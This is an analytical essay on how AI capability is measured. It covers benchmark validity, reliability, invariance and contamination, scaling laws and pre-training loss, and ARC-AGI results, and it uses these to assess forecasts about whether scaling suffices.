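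The choice of examples can also make a mechanism look more reliable than it is. In their study of the Llama model, Yang and colleagues intervened only on prompts that the model had answered correctly. This is a reasonable way to study how the model succeeds, but researchers can learn little from it about what happens when the model fails. To judge whether a model forms abstractions generally, they would need to choose new rules without knowing whether the model could learn them, and look for the right variable in its failures as well as its successes.

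Failing to find a rule in a network is weak evidence that the network hasn't learned one. Networks that had learned to multiply modulo a prime number seemed to use all the frequencies at once, which suggested a messier method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that researchers had been using the wrong mathematical description. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, since the first six powers are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 by 6, which are 3² and 3³, you can add the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5. The network was adding exponents in this way on a circle. Once the researchers described each number by its exponent, the network's activity showed only a few frequencies.

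Vafa and colleagues' test avoids this problem because it does not depend on how a network stores information. But the researchers still have to specify which situations count as the same, so a network that represents the world in a different but equally good way could fail their test.

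## Checking that a score means the same for a machine as for a person

Outsiders cannot examine the activity inside most leading commercial models, so they have to rely mainly on test scores to compare these models with people. Psychologists interpret a score only after checking that the test measures the intended ability, gives about the same result when repeated, and works the same way for every group that takes it.

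A test that passes these checks for one group can fail them for another. Vocabulary is a good measure of general ability in people, probably because people work out the meanings of most words from context, and those who reason well learn more words from the same books. But every word in an ordinary vocabulary test appears many times in a language model's training data, so the model's score is a poor measure of how well it reasons, even though the questions and the marking are the same.

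### Whether a test measures the ability in its name

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its designers claim it measures. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading AI conferences up to 2024, with the help of 29 experts. About 78% of the benchmark papers defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Only 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured the intended concept, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

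Questions borrowed from human exams can give a misleading measure of a model's ability. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with. A model's success on those questions would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

On 46 papers that two reviewers read, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The percentages are therefore approximate, but weaknesses this common are unlikely to be an artefact of the reviewing.

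Another check is to compare different tests. Two reasoning tests should rank models in much the same order, and a reasoning test and a knowledge test should agree less. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied this check to 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Tests of different abilities often agreed as closely as tests of the same ability, while tests of the same safety concept often agreed only weakly. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format agreed more closely than benchmarks on the same subject.

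BBQ, a set of questions about people from different social groups, seems to be mislabelled as a bias benchmark. Companies often publish its accuracy score as their only measure of bias, but Desai and colleagues found that this score ranked models more like the reasoning tests did than like the other bias tests did. A model can lose marks by misreading questions, without being prejudiced, and a prejudiced model that reasons well may score better than it should.

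The result for abilities is harder to interpret, because tests of different abilities also correlate in people, and differences in release date raise all the correlations among models. The reasoning tests may therefore measure reasoning, in models whose reasoning and knowledge improved together. Even so, a high score on a "reasoning" benchmark is poor evidence that a model is especially strong at reasoning rather than better in general.

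### How much a score varies

Reliability is how consistent a score is when the measurement is repeated. A score can vary because the test-taker had a lucky day, or because a different set of questions might have suited them better. Only 16% of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, includes 40 research-level physics questions in its Intelligence Index and gives each model five attempts at each question. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 72% and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 69%. If the 40 questions are a random sample of the questions physicists might have set, a score of 72% has a standard error of between 3 and 7 points, depending on how often the model's five attempts at a question agree. The comparison is somewhat more precise because both models answered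 the same questions, but a three-point lead is still weak evidence that Astra is better at physics.

However, the company dropped 30 of the 70 questions in the full set because seven leading models had solved them on every attempt. A model that solves all of those 30 and 72% of the rest would score 84% on the full set. Dropping the easy questions helps to distinguish between the best models, but the percentage no longer measures how much physics a model can do.

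Repeating a test is also less informative for a machine than for a person. A model set to always choose its most probable token gives nearly the same answers on every run, so its score looks almost perfectly reliable. But Kearns cites several studies in which paraphrasing the questions, or changing the names in arithmetic problems, shifted models' scores drastically. Testers need to vary the wording as well as repeat the run to measure a model's reliability.

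### Equal totals and unequal abilities

Measurement invariance is the condition that equal ability gives equal expected scores whichever group the test-taker belongs to. For a single question, it means that

P(correct | ability, group) = P(correct | ability)

so that once you know a test-taker's ability, learning whether it is a person or a machine doesn't change the chance of a right answer.

Suppose a test has 20 questions. Sixteen can be answered within one session, and the other four are about a card game that the tester taught the day before. A woman and a machine both take it:

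| | Within one session (16) | Taught the day before (4) | Total (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 13 | 3 | 16 |
| Machine | 16 | 0 | 16 |

The woman and the machine both scored 80% on the 20-question test, but their scores matched only because of its mix of questions. Four questions required memory from one session to the next. The machine missed all four and got the other 16 right, while the woman missed one of the four and three of the others. If a new test had equal numbers of the two kinds of question, she could expect about 78% and the machine 50%.

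Comparing one person with one machine is not enough to show that a test lacks invariance, since a person with amnesia might produce the same pattern as the machine. Psychologists instead take groups of people and machines with the same total score and check what share of each group got each question right. If 75% of the people remembered a rule of the card game and none of the machines did, that question is much harder for machines than their total score suggests. Psychologists call this differential item functioning.

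Matching test-takers on their total score weakens the comparison, because that total includes the suspect questions. Researchers can match on the other 16 questions instead, but then they have to assume that those 16 work the same way for both groups. They cannot tell from the scores alone whether the memory questions are unusually hard for machines or the others are unusually easy for them, so they have to decide which questions to use as the fair standard.

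For a battery of tests, invariance also requires that factor analysis find the same abilities in both groups, and that each test have a similar loading in both. The evidence so far is discouraging. Ilić and Gignac found that the categories of human ability fitted AI models' scores badly. In Haznitrama and colleagues' small sample, models' scores on picture matrices were almost unrelated to their other scores, though these tests load well on g in people. Neither study formally tested invariance, which would require large numbers of people and of independently developed models to answer the same questions.

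In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr and colleagues (2025) argue that psychologists calibrated human tests on a human population, and that using them on machines without new evidence risks misdescribing what the tests measure. This is a good reason not to give a model an IQ, but a weaker reason to stop using the questions. Questions about fractions are relevant to whether a model can do fractions, whoever wrote them. Tests designed for machines also cannot by themselves show how machines compare with people.

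### A claim of complete incompatibility

Reddy (2025), in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, claims that the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities is fundamentally incompatible with language models. The evidence comes from test answers by eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, marked in two ways. Exact matching accepted only the expected answer, word for word, while a separate language model judged whether an answer contained the right idea in any wording.

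On crystallized knowledge, every model scored 100% by exact matching but only 25% to 62% from the judge. This gap cannot reflect what the models knew, because an answer identical to the expected one must contain the right idea, so the judge's marks should have been at least as high. Reddy's own example shows the opposite pattern. A model replies with a full sentence about Paris, which fails the exact match, but the judge accepts it. The obvious explanation is a fault in the marking, but Reddy treats the result as proof that the theory does not apply to machines.

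The IQ scores look wrong too. The judge scored GPT-5 higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash in all four abilities tested, yet GPT-5 got an IQ of 100 and Gemini 121. Reddy also emphasises that the two ways of marking correlated at only 0.175 overall, but that figure includes the knowledge questions, and the correlations for the other three abilities were between 0.33 and 0.69.

The paper's "theorems" add no support. In one, Reddy lists four sources for the general factor in language models, such as correlations in the training data and the way software splits text into tokens, and asserts that human g shares none of them. Reddy needs to establish this conclusion but gives no derivation. In another, Reddy calculates the probability of eight models all getting 50 questions right as about 10^−120, which assumes that each model had a 50% chance of getting each question right. If each had a 99.9% chance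 of getting each easy question right, the probability would be 67%.

One finding does seem credible and useful. In quantitative reasoning, GPT-5 scored 97% when marked by the judge and 28% when marked by exact matching, presumably because it surrounded correct answers with explanation. Testers who use exact matching will badly underestimate models. A better marking scheme would fix this problem, which is not evidence against the theory of human abilities.

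### Memorised questions and flattering conditions

Contamination means that a model's training data included the test questions or their answers. Suppose a model could answer 60% of a test without having seen the questions, but a fifth of them were in its training data and it remembers all the answers. It will score 68%, which could put it ahead of a better model that had never seen the test.

A contaminated model tends to do better on old questions than on equally hard ones written after its training ended. It may also complete a test question from its opening words, or do worse when a tester rewords the questions. A drop after rewording is the least conclusive of these signs, because a model can be sensitive to wording without having memorised anything.

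Developers can also train a model on many questions that resemble a test without using the test itself. A score that rises on the targeted benchmark but not on other tests of the same ability is a sign of this. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that leading models gained 30 percentage points in a year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions designed to be hard for AI. Either real progress or practice on similar questions could produce such a gain, so it matters whether scores also rose on less famous tests.

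Choosing which results to publish has a similar effect. If a company tests ten equally good versions of a model, and each score has a standard error of 3 points, the best score will on average be almost 5 points too high. Kearns cites evidence that selective reporting by companies distorted the rankings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. A score inflated this way should fall when someone else tests the published version on new questions.

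Test conditions affect a score even when nobody is trying to raise it. On the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which cost ten times as much per task. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, scored 36 at its highest setting. Which model scores higher therefore depends on the settings, much as Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended on its harness. This is visible only when models are run at several settings. People also do better with more time, so a fair comparison should include how much time or money each side had.

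Human scores can mislead just as easily. Only 32% of the papers in the review by Bean and colleagues compared models with a human baseline. Aguilera Briones points out that "better than the average human" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or what access and effort they had. The choice of comparison group can change the verdict. A model that scores 70% might beat hurried online volunteers who average 60% but lose to specialists who average 85% with reference books.

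### Keeping the questions private

PYMNTS, a news site about payments, reported that Artificial Analysis had rebuilt its index so that AI companies could not train on most of it. This is broadly right, but the move to private questions had begun by early September 2026, when Artificial Analysis added more private test sets "to prevent gaming" and dropped a science benchmark that the best models had saturated. It announced the new version on 27 October, and the only change it lists for November is a regrading of the physics test.

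"Most" means 60% of the index by weight, made up of five tests whose questions or answers are private. These tests cover business projects, office software, programming, factual knowledge and physics. The other 40% of the index is public.

Keeping test questions private makes it difficult for a model to memorise the answers, but a company can still prepare its model with similar questions. Artificial Analysis publishes samples from two of the private tests, which show developers what to expect. It also has to send the questions to commercial models over the internet, so whether the questions stay secret depends partly on the companies not storing them.

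The samples can help detect contamination. Artificial Analysis adjusted the public questions in its factual knowledge test so that models scored the same on them as on the private ones. If a future model scores much higher on the public questions, it has probably seen them before.

In the new index, the best open-weights model (one whose parameters anyone can download or soon will be able to) was 12 points behind the leader, compared with 3 points in the previous version. The gaps were widest on two public tests, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam and a set of scientific research tasks, so the change is not clear evidence that open models had trained on the old tests and did worse on the private questions. The company also changed several tests at once, and the new tasks could simply be harder in ways that favour the leading commercial models.

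### Prediction without invariance

A score can be useful even if it means something different for a machine than for a person. A company choosing between two models can use a test that predicts which will do better on next month's work, whether or not either model reasons as a person does.

This is a good reply as long as the prediction comes from data on machines. Suppose that, among people who score 80% on an exam, three-quarters can go on to run a month-long project. Part of the reason is that people who pass exams can also remember things from one day to the next. A machine with the same score may lack that ability, so the figure for people does not apply to it. Researchers would need a separate rule for machines, based on comparing their scores with their later results. Without invariance, the score can still rank models, but it cannot show that a machine is as capable as a person with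 the same score.

Some evidence suggests that AI scores predict performance on new tasks. Zhou and colleagues' demand ratings helped to predict individual answers on new benchmarks. Kearns's estimates of models' abilities predicted scores on most unseen tasks better than a method based on scaling laws.

A model's score on one test can be a poor predictor of its score on another. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which models carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score, 67%. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which uses the same kind of interface for scientific research, it scored 34%, far behind GPT-6 Astra's 63%. Six models led at least one of the index's nine tests.

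All of this evidence concerns how well tests predict other tests. Some benchmarks are designed to be closer to real work. FrontierCode 2.0, for example, gives models programming tasks from real projects and assesses whether the projects' maintainers would accept the result, but automatic checks and another language model make that judgement, not the maintainers. To show that a score predicts useful work, researchers would need to record models' scores before employers start using the models and then measure how well the work turned out, as psychologists have done with job applicants.

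## Working out what scale contributed

To credit scale with a gain in ability, researchers need to know what more computation would have achieved with everything else unchanged. The ideal experiment would compare four models. Two would have a small amount of pre-training and two a large amount, and one model in each pair would also have reinforcement learning. Suppose that without reinforcement learning, the model with less pre-training scores 5% on a test and the one with more scores 10%. With reinforcement learning, the scores are 15% and 60%. The extra pre-training then adds 5 points without reinforcement learning and 45 points with it. Because the gain from each depends on the other, the 60% can't be divided into a share from pre-training and a share from reinforcement learning.

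Companies rarely publish all four results, but they have published enough to compare some models that differ mainly in pre-training and others that differ mainly in what came after it.

### What more pre-training buys

Researchers can measure the effect of pre-training with a single number, the loss. They take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave each correct next token, then average the results. If a model gave three successive correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.69, and the loss is 0.92. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0.

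In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and found that the loss follows a power law. If C is the amount of computation, and the developers divide it well between a bigger model and more text, then

loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the computation multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, so the loss falls by about 11%. The next tenfold increase takes 11% off what remains. Halving the loss would take 2^20, or about a million, times the computation. These returns are poor but regular. Some of the trends held while the quantities grew more than ten-million-fold, which gave companies a reason to expect a much larger model to be worth its price.

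Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers had been dividing the computation badly. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), they trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is an estimate of the floor, the part of the text that no model could predict. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, which gives a loss of 1.99. Hoffmann's group used about the same computation to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives 1.94. Chinchilla scored about 68% on MMLU, the general knowledge benchmark, and Gopher 60%. That gain of 8 points came from a better recipe and hardly any extra computation, so even an improvement in pre-training is not necessarily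 due to scale.

### Smooth losses and sudden abilities

A model's loss can fall without a matching gain in a particular ability. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did no better than guessing and large ones did much better. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters got almost no three-digit additions right.

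Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the marking can create the jump. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a mark only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10:

| Accuracy on each token | Accuracy on the whole answer |
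|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If only fully correct answers count, a model that improves steadily on single tokens will seem to learn nothing for a long time and then learn very fast. When Schaeffer's group gave GPT-3 credit for partly correct sums, its scores rose smoothly with model size. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities occurred under two scoring rules. The group also produced sudden jumps in the scores of image networks by choosing a strict rule.

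This probably explains many of the jumps, and it fits the small network that learned addition modulo 113, where the rule developed long before the test score rose. But all-or-nothing marking is sometimes appropriate, since a program with one wrong token may not run. Finding a smooth measure after an ability appears also isn't the same as predicting the ability beforehand.

One item on Wei's list is relevant to the four-model experiment. Writing out a chain of reasoning helped large models but did little for small ones, so at least in those models, the benefit of test-time compute depended on the amount of pre-training.

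### OpenAI's record of its base models

A base model is a language model after pre-training and before reinforcement learning. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's base models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The paper calls the loss log-perplexity and measures it on code from OpenAI's own codebase that the company had held back from training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and it is below 0.8 for newer models. Pachocki writes that OpenAI began producing groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics when it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76. The typical (geometric mean) probability that a model assigned to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the model at 0.76.

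Most of the fall in pretraining loss is recent. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the losses of the 13 models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) takes the chart as confirmation of the claim in his title, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

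He is right that the loss is still falling, but the chart plots it against dates, and he would like to see it plotted against computation. Under the 2020 scaling law, reducing the loss from 0.99 to 0.76 would take about 200 times as much computation. If OpenAI used less than that, better methods or data must have caused the rest of the drop. The estimate is rough, because Kaplan's group measured the exponent on general text, and OpenAI has not published how much computation it used.

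The choice of text matters too. A developer can lower the loss on code by putting more code in the training data, without making the model better at predicting text about history or law. Pachocki himself warns that loss on code is a poor way to judge GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data.

Tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, also complicate the comparison. If one tokenizer cuts a file into 300 tokens and a model's average loss per token is 0.9, the total loss is 270. If another tokenizer cuts the same file into 270 longer tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well will have an average loss of 1.0. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. GPT-4o's base model could therefore be a bigger improvement on GPT-4's than the chart shows.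 Microsoft avoided the problem by using OpenAI's test set and tokenizer for its MAI-2 Base, which scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) also offers a less dramatic explanation for the acceleration. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then applied two years of research at once, in a model from about March 2026. If so, the steep line shows OpenAI catching up, and extending it would exaggerate future progress. OpenAI's own explanation is compatible with this. The company attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computation, without dividing the credit between them, and a smaller part to AI systems helping with the work.

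### Better models with the same loss

Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that reinforcement learning does not affect a base model's loss. Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the losses of Anthropic's models in reply to OpenAI. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives his comparison of OpenAI's models. The index is Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

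| Model | Loss of the base model | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

These models fill three of the four places in the ideal experiment. GPT-4o has the weaker base and does not reason at length before answering. GPT-4.5 has a better base and gains 10 points over GPT-4o. The reasoning model o3 has nearly the same loss as GPT-4o and gains 22. None of them combines GPT-4.5's base with o3's reinforcement learning, so we can't tell how much more the better base would have added with that training. The experiment is also imperfect because OpenAI trained all these models further after the base stage and changed other details between them.

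Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index. thezvi concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after the base stage, apart from GPT-4.5. Epoch AI similarly finds that its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for models that don't reason.

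In the narrow sense, scaling contributed little to OpenAI's progress in those years. Whether it contributed in the broad sense depends on how reliably more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning improve a model. When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it published charts showing the model's score on the AIME mathematics competition rising steadily with the logarithm of the computation used for each. But the computation axes had no numbers, so outsiders could not work out how much computation a given gain had required.

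IT之家 reports that Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, and many used far fewer. Outside estimates for GPT-4, released in 2023, are about 2 × 10^25. Most of the new models therefore used less than five times as much training computation as GPT-4, which would reduce the loss by less than 8% under the 2020 scaling law. This suggests that better methods and data account for much of their advantage over GPT-4, though the comparison leaves out the computation the models use when answering.

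### Grid puzzles as a natural experiment

The ARC-AGI puzzles provide a longer record because the first set has stayed the same since 2019, while developers have changed their models in different ways. The Decoder reports Chollet's figures for GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5 mini* gives those for July and August 2025.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Reasons at length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
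| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | Not tested | No |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | About 5% | Not tested | No |
| December 2024 | o3 (preview) | 76–88% | Not tested | Yes |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | About 10% | 0% | No |
| April 2025 | o3 (released version) | 53% | About 3% | Yes |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 67% | 16% | Yes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 mini | 54% | 4% | Yes |

From GPT-3 to GPT-4.5, OpenAI increased pre-training enormously, but its models' scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose by only about 10 points. Chollet considers this clear evidence that larger pre-training does not by itself produce flexible intelligence. The marking could have hidden some progress, since a grid with one wrong cell gets no credit. A weak base model can't explain GPT-4.5's result, because GPT-4.5 came out two months after the o3 preview and had a better base model than the released version of o3.

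The preview of o3 differed from GPT-4o in at least three ways. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to make it reason at length. It had also trained o3 on about three-quarters of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize did not test a version trained without them, so nobody outside OpenAI knows how much they helped. The third difference was the amount of computation used on each puzzle. o3 scored 75.7% with 6 attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. The model and the method were the same in both cases, so the 12-point gain measures the effect of scale in the broad sense, here about 170 times the computation. At the lower setting, o3 was already about 70 points ahead of GPT-4o.

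Two later models help rule out pre-training as the cause. GPT-5 mini, a small, cheap model in its family, scored more than five times as high as GPT-4.5 on ARC-AGI-1. GPT-5.2's base loss was close to GPT-4's, by thezvi's reading of the chart, but it solved 79% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles when Beger and colleagues tested it with the usual digits.

ARC-AGI-2 is less informative about causes because several things changed as scores rose. The best models went from about 3% in May 2025 to a verified score of 92.5% in July 2026, and Epoch AI now lists a best score of 96%. During those months companies expanded reinforcement learning, which xAI said it had run at the scale of pre-training for Grok 4. Models also reasoned for longer, and developers probably trained them on many similar puzzles, as ARC Prize suspects. From early 2026, OpenAI's base models were also improving quickly.

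Outsiders can't separate these four causes. They would need each base model's score before reinforcement learning, the amount of computation used in each stage, and the number of ARC-like puzzles in the training data. Companies publish almost none of this. OpenAI, for example, credits GPT-6 Astra to years of research and large investments in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend), but doesn't say how much each contributed.

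### A solver with no neural network

Researchers can also test how far a program gets on the same puzzles without pre-training. AlexNot, which Nicky Case and Nora Danger released in December 2026, contains no neural network. It searches for a short program that turns the first grid of each example into the second. Case and Danger describe the search as evolutionary in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, meaning that it varies its candidate programs and keeps the better ones. A candidate is better if it is simpler or makes fewer mistakes. If the example grids took 500 bits to store, for instance, a 100-bit program that needed 50 bits of corrections would be a good explanation, and a 450-bit list of special cases would be a bad one.

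AlexNot can't try every possible program because there are far too many, so it also uses hand-written pattern-matchers to guide its search. These are based on core knowledge, the ideas about objects, numbers and space that Chollet assumes people solving his puzzles already have.

AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, or 16 of the 120. Each puzzle took 30 seconds of processor time and cost $0.000035. GPT-4.5 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-2, despite some of the largest pre-training of its time. A system can therefore solve a small share of these puzzles without scale, and even without learning from a large dataset.

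But some of the credit belongs to Case and Danger. They decided which ideas to build in, and they worked with a published set of puzzles they could inspect. In Chollet's formula, this counts as prior knowledge and lowers the system's intelligence. The best language models score above 90%, and nobody has shown that AlexNot's method would reach that level with more computation.

Case and Danger then combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural network that won the 2025 ARC Prize contest. The combined system scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, which they take as evidence that neural and symbolic methods work better together than alone. NVARC had won with about 24%, but the two scores may come from different puzzles, so the difference does not measure what AlexNot added. The contest also accepts two answers per grid, so almost any second solver will help if it solves puzzles the first one misses.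 Because the contest limits hardware, even the combined score is far below those of commercial models.

Case and Danger call the project a proof of concept and do not want the field to go back to purely symbolic AI. But the project weakens one argument for scaling, that only a very large learning system could find an unfamiliar rule from a handful of examples.

### How the forecasts turned out

Marcus predicted in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that scaling would not lead to general intelligence. He said that even with more data, the systems would have trouble with facts, reasoning and unusual cases. In late 2025 he declared that he had been right, writing in *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead*, "I said it would never work. It didn't." If he meant pre-training alone, the ARC-AGI-1 record up to GPT-4.5 and the equal losses of GPT-4o and o3 support him. But losses have fallen since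 then, which shows that pre-training itself had not stopped improving.

Marcus explains the gains of 2026 differently from the companies. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he credits much of the recent progress to symbolic tools, such as programs that run and check a model's code, and sees it as a vindication of combining neural networks with symbols. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show that harnesses matter. But Astra also far outscored GPT-5.6 Sol when both used the Standard harness, so the model had improved too. To test Marcus's explanation, researchers could run several generations of models with and without the tools and see how much of the progress disappears.

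Chollet's forecast was more specific and has proved more accurate. He predicted that larger pre-training would not solve his puzzles and that systems would have to adapt to each new problem while working on it. Scores rose when models began to reason at length, much as he expected. He was less accurate about how the solution would work. The Decoder describes his plan for a system where a neural network suggests ideas and a separate symbolic search assembles them into a program. As far as the companies have disclosed, the leading models instead search mostly in text that the network itself writes.

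One of LeCun's forecasts failed. In a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that no text explains that an object resting on a table will move when someone pushes the table, so even a vastly larger successor to GPT-3 would not learn it. Language models were answering such questions within about two years. A correct answer to that exact question proves little, because models could have trained on the interview, which became well known, but they now handle many similar questions. His broader forecast, that scaling language models will not produce human-level intelligence, is still open. It is mainly about systems that predict text, and he has conceded that some of them now also search.

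Sutskever said in December 2024 that pre-training as people knew it would end, because there is only one internet. OpenAI's pre-training losses have since fallen faster than before, which is not what we would expect if it were running out of data. He could answer that OpenAI changed the training recipe by adding more code or model-written text, and that this is the research he was calling for. His claim was about the narrow sense, and judging it would require knowing what the new base models trained on. His complaint that models generalise much worse than people doesn't depend on the loss.

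Those who expect scaling to suffice usually mean scaling in the broad sense. In early 2025 Altman wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, including computation at answer time. Marcus counts this among the failed forecasts, but GPT-4.5's failure on the puzzles is evidence against a different claim. The later scores of reasoning models fit Altman's version, although the low computation figures for Claude suggest that he gives too little credit to better methods. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories in the ten-ability battery, despite the reinforcement learning in between, so the results don't show that every ability improves with scale.

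The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 AI researchers for its 2025 report on the future of AI research, and 76% of those who answered thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The respondents were volunteers, mostly from universities, so they may not represent the people who build the largest models. It is also unclear from the wording what counts as scaling. Respondents who were thinking of ever larger versions of GPT-4 had good reason to be doubtful. If "current approaches" included reasoning models, there has been less time to test the forecast, and the respondents answered before nearly all of the progress on ARC-AGI-2.

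Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when OpenAI's loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take a little over five months at METR's figure for the recent rate, and more than three years at the earlier rate. The loss will be easy to check if OpenAI keeps publishing it, but the abilities will be harder to check because Pachocki says he doesn't know what they will be, and almost any impressive new result could seem to confirm the forecast.
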